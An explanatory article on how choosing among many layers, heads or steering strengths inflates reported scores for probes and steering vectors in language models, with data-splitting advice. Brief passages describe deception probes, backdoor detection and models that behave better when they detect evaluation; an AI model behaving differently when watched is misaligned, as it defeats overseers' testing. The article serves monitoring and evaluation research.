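# Selection Overfitting in Probing and Steering Language Models, and How to Evaluate on Held-Out Data

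## What is chosen when a model is probed or steered

Selection overfitting occurs when a researcher tries many versions of a method, keeps the one with the best score, and reports that score as though no search had taken place. Part of the best score is usually luck, which does not carry over to new data, so the reported score overstates how well the method works. The problem is an old one in statistics, and it arises easily when researchers read a property off a language model's internal activations (probing) or alter those activations to change what the model writes (steering). Both techniques take little compute to run, and both require choosing which part of the model to use. Steering also requires choosing how strongly to alter the activations. Theory offers little help with these choices, so researchers tend to try many settings and compare the scores.

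### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector and leaves the rest in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the vector h after layer ℓ, in simplified form, as

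h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention term, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Activations are the values that the stream and its components take while the model processes a particular text, unlike the weights, which stay the same across texts.

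The attention term is the sum of what several attention heads in each layer add to the stream. The heads work in parallel, each with its own weights and its own pattern of which tokens to draw on. LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a researcher looking for where it represents some property can examine 32 points along the stream or 1,024 separate heads.

### Probes

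A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the input or output from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector x by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = sigmoid(θ · x)

Here θ is the list of weights and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, records x at a chosen layer and token, and adjusts θ until the predictions fit the labels. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations carry information about the property but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not that the model uses that information.

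Many studies report a probe's AUROC instead of its accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It has the advantage of not depending on a threshold, but using a probe requires choosing one, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when the threshold is strict. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Google's Gemini. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that involved falsification. When it allowed 1%, the probe caught 18.9%.

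### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. The commonest way to build one takes two sets of prompts, one that exhibits the behaviour and one that does not, and subtracts the average activations at some layer:

v = (mean of h with the behaviour) − (mean of h without it)

During generation the researcher replaces h at that layer with

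h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. At zero the model is unchanged, and a negative value pushes it away from the behaviour.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, followed this procedure on 36 multiple-choice datasets about the conduct of AI assistants. For honesty, a pair might consist of the question "Is the sky often blue?" followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". They averaged the differences over 250 examples at layer 13 of a Llama 2 chat model, a layer taken from earlier work, and mostly used a steering strength of 1. They then measured how far steering shifted the balance between the two answers on 500 other examples. The average shift was in the intended direction, but about a third of the examples shifted the opposite way. When effects vary this much, their average can differ noticeably from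 one sample of questions to the next, which matters when someone compares such averages and keeps the highest.

### A worked recipe: Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) combined probing and steering in a method that illustrates most of the choices involved in each. The aim was to make models give fewer false answers on TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories written to test for common misconceptions. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3's answer was that you may develop arthritis. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Even "No comment" qualifies, so the benchmark rates informativeness separately. In 2021 the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and a human participant on 94%.

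Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA purely as a test set, and for their own baselines they ruled out tuning any prompt or setting on its questions. Inference-Time Intervention needs labelled examples and takes them from the benchmark itself, so it has to divide the questions between different uses. It works as follows:

1. Li and colleagues turn the benchmark into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each with a label of true or false. They run the model on every pair and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
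2. For each head they train a linear probe on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on another. In LLaMA-7B many heads do no better than chance. The best one, in layer 14, reaches 83.3%.
3. They rank the heads by this accuracy and keep the top K.
4. For each of these heads they take a direction θ that separates true from false answers, and measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. As the model writes each token, they add ασθ to the head's output, so that α counts standard deviations.

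The direction θ can be the probe's weights or the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. Li and colleagues compared the two on LLaMA-7B and adopted the difference of means, which scored better. They had no theoretical argument for the values of K and α, so they ran a sweep and chose K = 48 and α = 15. In the main evaluation, they computed the directions on one half of the questions and scored the model on the other half, then swapped the halves.

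In the headline result, the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA-7B, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues describe this score as truthfulness, but it is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. Truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. They also applied the same directions and settings to three other benchmarks without further tuning. LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains are similar in size to its multiple-choice gain on TruthfulQA, from 25.7% to 28.8%, which is some evidence that the effect does not come only from tuning to one benchmark.

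The recipe is still in use, although Alpaca is long obsolete. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) includes it as a baseline, with the top 48 heads by probe accuracy and α picked from six values on held-out data. TruthfulQA is also still in use, but its creators now recommend a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that a model could do well on the older multiple-choice format by avoiding options that paraphrase one another. The new version is also flawed. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from six surface features, such as the number of negations and the length of the answer, that separated correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy without access to the questions. A truthfulness probe could exploit the same cues, and separating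 the questions used for choosing from those used for reporting, however carefully, would not prevent this because the fault would be in the data.

### How the choices multiply

A researcher following the recipe must decide at least which labelled examples to use, how to word them, which token to record, whether to work on heads or on the residual stream, what kind of probe to train, how to rank the heads, how many to keep, which direction to use, how strongly to push, and which score counts as success. One complete set of choices is a configuration. The configurations that a researcher tried or could have picked form the candidate set. Most choices have only a few sensible options, but the numbers of options multiply, so there are many possible configurations. The grid below varies five of the choices and holds the rest fixed.

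| Choice | Options | Configurations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the examples | 3 | 3 |
| Token at which to record activations | 2 | 6 |
| Direction (probe weights or difference of means) | 2 | 12 |
| Number of heads, K | 5 | 60 |
| Steering strength, α | 6 | 360 |

Ranking the 1,024 heads is a further selection step. Plain steering on the residual stream also involves many options, since 32 layers, six strengths and three wordings make 576 configurations.

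Published studies can produce many candidate probes. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computes one probe per layer, so a model with N layers yields N candidates from a single dataset. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes by varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the set of facts in the training examples, the tokens they averaged over, and the layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained from different random starting points varied enough that it was worth training many and selecting among them.

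### Fitting, selection and test sets

A sound evaluation divides data into three separate sets. Researchers use the fitting set to train a probe or compute a steering vector, the selection set (which many papers call the validation set) to choose among configurations, and the test set only to report the chosen configuration's result. Kramár and colleagues kept these sets separate when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. No prompt appeared in more than one set, and they picked the threshold for raising an alarm on validation data before measuring errors on test data.

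Researchers seldom confuse the fitting set with the test set, since everyone who trains classifiers learns to score them on new examples. The selection set is easier to overlook. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of a model's 32 layers, scores them all on the same 200 new questions, and reports the highest score, 76% at layer 17, as the probe's accuracy. That figure is biased upward because the researcher used the 200 questions to choose the layer, even though no probe was trained on them. A probe whose true accuracy is 70% will score between 67% and 73% on 200 questions only about two times in three, depending on which questions are drawn. Taking the highest of 32 scores favours layers that happened to score well on these questions, so layer 17 would on average score below 76% on another 200.

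Layer 17 may still be a good choice, perhaps the best one, but its score is not a reliable estimate of performance on fresh data, because the researcher used the 200 questions as a selection set and had no test set. Selection inflation is the amount by which the winning configuration's score on the selection set exceeds its expected score on fresh data. Its size depends on how many configurations were compared, how similar they are, and how many questions there were.

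Papers often report scores for the best layer. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), for example, reports that each probe's accuracy at the best layer is at least 80% on every natural-language benchmark. The reliability of such a figure depends on which data were used to choose the layer.

### What rests on these numbers

Some claims that depend on such scores have practical consequences. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini to catch misuse. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model check each request, so developers have good reason to rely on one if its measured error rates are accurate. If selection has made those rates look better than they are, more attacks get through, or more legitimate users set off an alarm, than the developers planned for. The same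 applies to probes for deception. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) detected a hidden backdoor in a deliberately compromised model with an AUROC above 99%, which would reassure anyone hoping to monitor models for concealed intentions.

Steering is also used in safety testing. Some models behave better when they detect that they are being evaluated. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a steering vector that suppresses this awareness, so that a model acts during a test as it would in deployment. An evaluator who overestimates how well the vector works will trust the test results too much.

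Selection poses a different risk for claims about where a model represents something. According to Barez and colleagues, searching for the most effective layer or token position has become a standard first step in steering and probing. Arditi and colleagues (2024) searched in this way for the vector that best controls whether a model refuses a request. Researchers can easily go on to claim that the behaviour is located at the layer or position that scored best. But if two layers differ by one percentage point on 200 questions, that claim depends on a difference of two answers.

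## How much the best of many configurations overstates its gain

Selection inflation is a form of the winner's curse. When bidders at an auction must estimate a lot's value, the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated it, so the winner tends to overpay. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of drilling leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In 2006 Smith and Winkler described the same problem for any decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value, and called it the optimizer's curse.

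The effect can produce a large apparent gain where there is none. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a scheme for matching refugees to cities in which no policy could do better than random assignment. A common evaluation method still estimated employment gains of around 60%. The method uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under other assignments, and if that model is biased, splitting the data does not remove the bias from the estimated gain. Researchers who probe or steer a language model have an easier task, because they can run any configuration on fresh questions and observe the result.

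### The noise in a single gain

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same 200 questions with and without steering. Each question scores +1 if steering corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 if correctness does not change. The average score is the measured gain. It equals the true gain, which is the average over all questions of that kind, plus an error that depends on which 200 questions the researcher drew.

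Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a study of systems that rewrite their own instructions, give the size of this error. If correctness changes on a share q of questions and the true gain is Δ, the standard error over n questions is

σ = √((q − Δ²) / n)

If steering changes correctness on 20% of questions and corrects as many answers as it makes wrong, then q = 0.2, Δ = 0 and σ = √(0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or about 3.2 percentage points. Questions whose correctness doesn't change add no noise, so the effect of an intervention is easier to measure when it changes fewer of them. In Hu and Tang's experiments, q − Δ² ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2, so this example is at the noisy end of that range.

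### The expected maximum

Now suppose the researcher tries k configurations, none of which has any true effect. Each measured gain is then roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the draws are independent, the largest has an expected value of σκ, where κ is the expected maximum of k standard normal variables:

κ = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k − 1) dx

Here φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. The integral weights each value x by the chance that one draw lands there and the other k − 1 fall below it. For two configurations the integral is 1/√π, so if neither configuration has a real effect, the better one will still show a gain of about 0.56 standard errors on average.

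For larger k, many authors use the approximation

expected maximum ≈ σ√(2 ln k)

This is an upper bound on the expected maximum. For any positive number t, exp(t × maximum) is one of the k terms exp(t × gain), so it cannot exceed their sum. That sum has an expected value of k exp(t²σ²/2), so taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality shows that the expected maximum is at most (ln k)/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k). The argument does not require the draws to be independent (Nobel, 2023, *Gaussian Extreme Values*).

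The bound overshoots because it replaces the largest term with the sum of all k terms, and the excess shrinks very slowly as k grows. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, urged statisticians to stop using this bound as an approximation unless the number of draws is "fantastically large". For 50 draws it gives 2.80, when the correct value is 2.25. They recommend instead the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.56/k, which is 2.28 for 50 draws. Any spreadsheet can compute it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives another formula, (0.2069 ln ln k + 0.942)⁴, for 2 to 100 million draws.

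The table applies the expected maximum to the steering example, with 200 questions and a standard error of 3.2 points.

| Independent configurations, k | Expected maximum, κ | √(2 ln k) | Average gain shown by the best, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 | 6.5 |
| 256 | 2.82 | 3.33 | 8.9 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 3.72 | 10.3 |

The best of 256 useless configurations appears to raise accuracy by 8.9 points, which would be a respectable result for a real method. The approximation gives 10.5 points, which is 18% too high. With only four configurations, it is 62% too high.

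Inflation grows slowly with the number of configurations and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Halving the sweep from 256 configurations to 128 lowers the inflation from 8.9 points to 8.2, while keeping all 256 and doubling the questions to 400 lowers it to 6.3. The earlier example scored probes at 32 layers on 200 questions. If every probe had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best would score 76.7% on average.

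Even testing a single configuration can overstate the gain if the researcher keeps it only when it beats the unsteered model. If the configuration has no true effect, the gains that pass this filter average 0.8 standard errors, or 2.5 points here. Hu and Tang calculate that when a change has a true effect of minus one standard error, the accepted results overstate that effect by 1.53 standard errors.

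### Correlated configurations

The configurations in a real sweep have correlated errors in their measured gains, because they all answer the same questions and the researcher compares them all with the same unsteered model. When answers are simply right or wrong and the true gains are close to zero, the correlation ρ between two measured gains is the fraction of one configuration's changes in correctness that the other also makes. Both start from the same baseline answer, so any change they share is in the same direction. Even two configurations that each changed correctness on a random 20% of questions would share a fifth of those changes, giving a ρ of 0.2.

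To see what correlation does to the maximum, split each error into a part common to all configurations, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part raises or lowers every score equally. It therefore has no influence on which configuration wins, and it averages zero over repeated draws of questions. Only the separate parts contribute to the expected maximum, which becomes

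σ√(1 − ρ) κ

The effective number of candidates is the number of independent configurations that would have the same expected maximum as the actual sweep. In the steering example, which sweeps 256 configurations, this number falls quickly as the overlap increases.

| Correlation, ρ | Effective number of candidates | Inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 106 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 6.3 |
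| 0.7 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.8 |

Hu and Tang's measurements on rewritten instructions imply a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.56. Adjacent layers may well be more alike than that, since each layer only adds to the residual stream. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, compared the geometry of its representations across layers. Layers 1 and 2 had a similarity of 0.90 with each other, and each had a similarity of 0.78 with layer 11.

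There is related evidence for steering. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a separate steering vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its mathematical reasoning, and many layers gave similar accuracy. They compared the average shift that each vector caused at the model's final layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Every pair had a similarity of at least 0.75, except for pairs that included the last layer's vector, which had a similarity of about 0.21 with the rest. The 28 layers fell into roughly three groups, so a sweep over them may behave more like a choice among a handful of options. This is only suggestive, because two vectors can push the model in similar directions and still change different answers. A researcher who has kept the result for each question can directly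 calculate how much the layers' results overlap.

Correlations in a real sweep are also uneven, with close neighbours more alike than distant layers, and there is no single accepted way to reduce them to one number. One approach is to group similar candidates and count the groups. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials of investment strategies to nine clusters in this way. Geneticists, who test many neighbouring DNA variants at once, have formulas based on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. One formula in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* is

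effective number = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/k)

where Var(λ) is the variance of the k eigenvalues. For 256 configurations with a uniform correlation of 0.7 this gives 131, far more than the 10 in the table. Geneticists use the formula to adjust significance tests, where the common error matters because it widens the range in which the maximum can fall, even though it leaves the average maximum unchanged. An effective number is therefore useful only for the purpose for which someone calculated it. Permutation tests avoid the problem by shuffling the data in a way that keeps the correlations intact.

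### When some configurations really are better

So far every configuration has been useless, which is the worst case for inflation. When true gains differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang work out how much, assuming that the true gains follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s and that each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation e. On average the winner's measured lead over the mean of all candidates is κ√(s² + e²). A fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real, and the remainder is inflation:

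inflation = κe² / √(s² + e²)

With 256 configurations and a standard error of 3.2 points, inflation is 8.9 points when all configurations have the same true gain (s = 0). It falls to 6.3 points when the true gains vary as much as the noise, and to 4.0 when they vary twice as much. The result also gives a rough ceiling on inflation in a published sweep. If the winner's true gain is at least the average candidate's, expected inflation cannot exceed the winner's expected measured lead over that average. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses similar reasoning. The scores of its top three candidate layers differ by less than 0.015, so choosing among them can add little inflation.

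Hu and Tang tested the formula on rewritten instructions, using scores from 600 questions. They repeatedly set aside some of the questions as a selection set, picked the best of four rewrites on it, and measured the winner's lead again on the remaining questions. With a selection set of 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead on that set remained on the other questions, depending on the task and the language model. Over selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. It overestimated the fraction where a few rewrites were extremely bad, because such rewrites widen the spread of true gains without making it easier to tell the good ones apart.

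They also examined 72 rewrites that a system had accepted in the first round of a run, before it had reused any questions. With 16 questions, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by an average of 9.1 points, and the formula predicted 9.0. With 64 questions the figures were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 they were 0.1 and 1.3. Predictions for particular tasks were sometimes off by several points, so the formula is better for estimating the rough size of the inflation than for correcting an individual result. It also covers only one round of selection, and inflation builds up over repeated rounds on the same questions.

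### Inflation and regret

A search can overstate the winning configuration's score, which is called selection inflation. It can also choose the wrong configuration. Selection regret is the expected score of the truly best configuration minus that of the one chosen. The table shows inflation and regret for a sweep in which 255 configurations do nothing and one has a real effect. As before, errors are independent and the standard error is 3.2 points.

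| True gain of the one good configuration | How often it wins | True gain of the winner, on average | Inflation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.6 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 63% | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 96% | 14.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Inflation nearly disappears when one configuration is clearly superior, because that configuration is selected whether or not it is lucky. A real gain of 5 points may be worth having, but it is usually missed because the luckiest of the useless configurations appears to gain about 8.9. Regret is greatest for intermediate gains like this one and disappears when all configurations are equally good, which is when inflation is greatest.

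Regret can therefore be negligible even when the reported score is misleading. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the layer it used for its probes with the best layer in a sweep, for three concepts in each of three models. The largest difference was 0.006 AUROC, which is too small to matter to someone who only wants a working probe.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, draw the same distinction for the settings that researchers tune when training a model. They call inflation "meta-overfitting" and reserve "overtuning" for the harm done when the search abandons a setting for another that has a better validation score but is actually worse. Overtuning happens only when validation scores are wrong, but some errors don't cause it, such as when every score is too high by the same amount.

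An analysis of published tuning runs from seven large studies found no overtuning in about 60% of the runs. In about 10%, the search ended with a worse setting than the first one it tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score. The frequency of overtuning varied between studies, from almost no runs in one to more than half in others.

### What the usual gap measures

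A common way to estimate the effect of selection is to take the highest test score of any configuration and subtract the test score of the configuration that won on the selection set. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), for example, reports an average difference of 0.034 for probes on models of brain recordings. This difference combines inflation and regret, and the test scores alone cannot separate them. The example below gives two possible sets of true accuracies for the same measured scores, all in percent.

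| Layer | Selection score | Test score | True accuracy, case A | True accuracy, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 15 | 72 | 74 | 70 | 74 |
| 20 | 69 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Suppose a researcher picks layer 10, but layer 15 has the highest test score, four points above layer 10's. If the layers are equally good, picking layer 10 loses no performance, and the whole gap is inflation in the test-selected score. If layer 15 really is better and its test score is accurate, the whole gap is regret, meaning performance lost by picking layer 10.

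Averaged over many repetitions, the gap equals the inflation from choosing on the test set, plus the regret from choosing on the selection set, minus the regret from choosing on the test set. If the two sets are the same size, the regrets cancel and the average gap equals the inflation, which would be 4.6 points for the sweep with one 10-point configuration. If the test set is so large that its scores are nearly exact, only the regret from choosing on the selection set remains, which would be 3.7 points for the same sweep.

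Subtracting the chosen configuration's test score from its selection score gives a better estimate of inflation, because the test set wasn't used to choose it. For layer 10 this is 73 − 70, or three points. Regret is harder to estimate because nobody knows which configuration is best, though a very large test set can come close to identifying it.

### A check on two prompt optimizers

Programs that search for better prompts choose among candidates as a researcher sweeping layers does, and their logs record every candidate. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) studied two of these programs in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. GEPA has a language model read transcripts of earlier attempts and propose new prompts, then returns the prompt with the highest validation score. SkillOpt edits a file of advice that accompanies the prompt, and accepts an edit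 only if it raises the score on a selection set. The researchers ran both programs on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They then tested the results on separate questions, 500 for HotpotQA and 250 for MATH-500.

For the DeepSeek V4 Flash runs, they calculated σ√(2 ln k) from the differences between the selected candidate and the starting one on each question. They also simulated the best of k candidates with no true effect, 20,000 times for each run. The table adds the exact expected maximum, σκ. All figures after the first two columns are in points.

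| Run | Questions used to choose | Candidates, k | σ√(2 ln k) | σκ | Simulated median (95th percentile) | Gain when choosing | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 (4.6) | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 5.9 (9.1) | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 (9.8) | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 (4.9) | +6.0 | +4.4 |

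In all four runs, the exact formula agrees with the simulated median to within 0.1 points and the approximation is too high. Both calculations treat the candidates as independent, but each optimizer builds new candidates from old ones, so the true noise level may be somewhat lower.

The two runs on MATH-500 show why the size of a gain means little without the size of the search. SkillOpt raised accuracy on its selection set from 78% to 84%. On 50 questions that is a difference of three answers, and 20 useless candidates would do as well about half the time. On the test set the gain shrank to 0.4 points, or one question in 250. GEPA also gained 6.0 points, but it had compared only three candidates on twice as many questions, and the gain exceeded the 95th percentile of the simulation. Most of it carried over to the test set. (GEPA's figures are for a composite score that also rewards correct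 formatting. Test accuracy alone rose by 5.6 points.)

Even when a gain holds up on fresh questions, and so isn't luck, it may not reflect the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Giummarra and colleagues examined the 18 test problems that the model got wrong with the original prompt and right with GEPA's. On 12 of them, the original prompt had led the model to use up its output limit without answering. On the other six, its answer had been mathematically correct but in the wrong format. They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics.

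With a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt again gained 6.0 points on 50 MATH-500 problems. This time 3.6 points remained on the test set, though that result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On HotpotQA it gained 15.6 points on the selection set and lost 3.2 on the test set. Giummarra and colleagues had no simulation of selection noise for this run, but 15.6 points is far above the noise level of the corresponding DeepSeek run, so luck in choosing may not be the whole explanation. SkillOpt started at 62.0 on the selection set, while the plain prompt scored 82.2 on the test set, a difference too large to come from the draw of 100 questions. The edit may have fixed a problem specific to SkillOpt's starting conditions. An estimate of selection noise can show that a small gain is untrustworthy, but a gain that exceeds the estimate still has to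 be tested on fresh data.

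## Splitting the data between fitting, choosing and reporting

To test a chosen configuration on fresh data, a researcher has to set that data aside before the search begins. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Decide which items belong together, such as several answers to one question, and treat each group as a unit.
2. Divide the groups at random into a fitting set, a selection set and a test set.
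3. Train every probe, or compute every steering vector, on the fitting set.
4. Score every configuration on the selection set and choose one. The choice includes any alarm threshold, steering strength or prompt wording.
5. Freeze the choice by writing down the configuration, the score that will count as the result, and the rules for handling unusable answers.
6. Run the frozen configuration on the test set once and report the score, whatever it is.

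A researcher who dislikes the result and returns to step 4 has turned the test set into a second selection set.

Between steps 5 and 6, you can retrain the chosen configuration on the fitting and selection sets combined, as *M13*, a university course unit on splitting data, recommends. This is legitimate because the test set is still untouched, and the extra examples usually help. In steering, a difference of means computed from more examples contains less noise and so tends to be slightly shorter, which means the same steering strength shifts the activations less. Scaling every vector to a fixed length avoids this.

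Any step that uses the labels has to come after the split in step 2. Steps that don't use the labels are less risky. In *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014) accept removing nearly constant variables from the whole dataset before splitting it, but call it a mistake to select predictive variables that way.

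### Items that must stay together

A random split protects the test set only if the items are independent, and many probing datasets contain near-copies. NQ-Swap, for example, pairs questions with supporting passages and replaces the answer in each passage, so that the passage contradicts what a language model learned in training. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect such conflicts. The data consisted of 852 sets of activations, arranged in pairs from the altered and conflict-free versions of the same example.

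Splitting these rows at random often put one version of an example in the training data and the other in the held-out data. At layer 8, accuracy on the held-out rows was 24.4%, far worse than guessing. The two versions have similar activations but opposite labels, so a probe that has learned to label one a conflict tends to mislabel the other as a conflict. When Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split, accuracy rose to 56%.

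Leakage of this kind usually inflates scores instead, because related items more often share a label. If a dataset contains five paraphrases of one false statement, a probe trained on four of them can recognise the fifth and score well without having learned anything about falsehood. Either way, the scores can't be trusted for comparing layers. Yen's row-level split selected layer 20, whose mean accuracy under the corrected split is 88%, about the best of any layer, so the leak may not have changed which layer was selected. By luck, the leak affected the strongest layers less than it affected layer 8.

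The right unit for splitting a dataset depends on how it was built. In TruthfulQA, the unit is at least the question, since the 5,918 question-and-answer pairs that Inference-Time Intervention uses come from only 817 questions. For statements generated from a template, a sentence and its negation belong in the same split. For claims taken from biographies, Yen grouped by person. For an AI agent's behavior, the natural unit is a whole run, since successive turns share most of their text.

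Grouping also affects the standard error, because seven answers to one question carry less information than answers to seven questions. Yen calculated confidence intervals by resampling people instead of claims. This made almost no difference because 67 positive claims came from 63 people, but it could make a large difference for TruthfulQA pairs.

### How large each set should be

A larger test set lets a researcher report the gain more precisely. The table below uses the standard error from the previous section, √((q − Δ²)/n), for an intervention that changes whether the model answers correctly on 20% of questions. The last column shows the smallest measured gain whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

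| Test questions | Standard error, in points | Smallest clear gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| 163 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 408 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 817 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Half of TruthfulQA is about 408 questions, so a test on half the benchmark has a standard error of roughly 2.2 points. If the true gain is 4.3 points, the measured gain will exceed the significance threshold only about half the time. The true gain must be about 6.2 points for an 80% chance of exceeding it. Half of TruthfulQA is therefore too small to reliably detect a steering gain of two or three points, however carefully the data are split.

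A noisy selection set makes the search more likely to pick the wrong configuration, but it does not bias the final report. In the earlier sweep of 256 configurations, one had a true gain of 10 points and the rest had no effect. The search picked the good configuration 63% of the time with 200 selection questions, and would pick it about 94% of the time with 400. If there are few candidates, or they are so similar that picking the wrong one makes little difference, those 200 extra questions would be more useful in the test set.

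According to *M13*, the convention is to use 60–70% of the data for fitting and 15–20% each for selection and testing. That split suits models that must learn many parameters from scratch. Probes and steering vectors often need fewer fitting examples. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) saw no significant improvement in truthfulness probes beyond 800 training examples per dataset. When they trained on more than 40 datasets, an average of 10 examples from each was enough for good results. Braun and colleagues built their steering vectors from 250 examples. With 817 questions, a reasonable division might be 200 for fitting, 209 for selection and 408 for testing, which gives standard errors of 3.1 points for selection and 2.2 for testing.

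### Nested cross-validation

When data are scarce, dividing them three ways can leave every set too small. Cross-validation instead uses every item for both training and testing. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts called folds, trains a probe on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this with a new probe until every fold has served as the test data. No probe is scored on an item it was trained on. But the score can still be inflated if the researcher makes some choices using all the data before cross-validating.

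Cancer researchers ran into this problem around 2000, when they began predicting tumour types from the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples. Probing is similar, because each activation vector has thousands of numbers and there are often only hundreds of examples. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples. When they chose genes using all the samples, a rule based on three genes appeared to misclassify 6.5% of them. When they repeated the choice of genes inside every fold, the error was about 15% for rules using more than seven genes. On a set of leukaemia samples, the same correction raised the error from zero to about 5%.

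Tuning even one setting can have a similar effect. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated datasets of 40 samples and 6,000 genes in which no gene had any relation to the class, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. When they tuned one setting of a classifier to minimise its cross-validated error, the lowest error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets.

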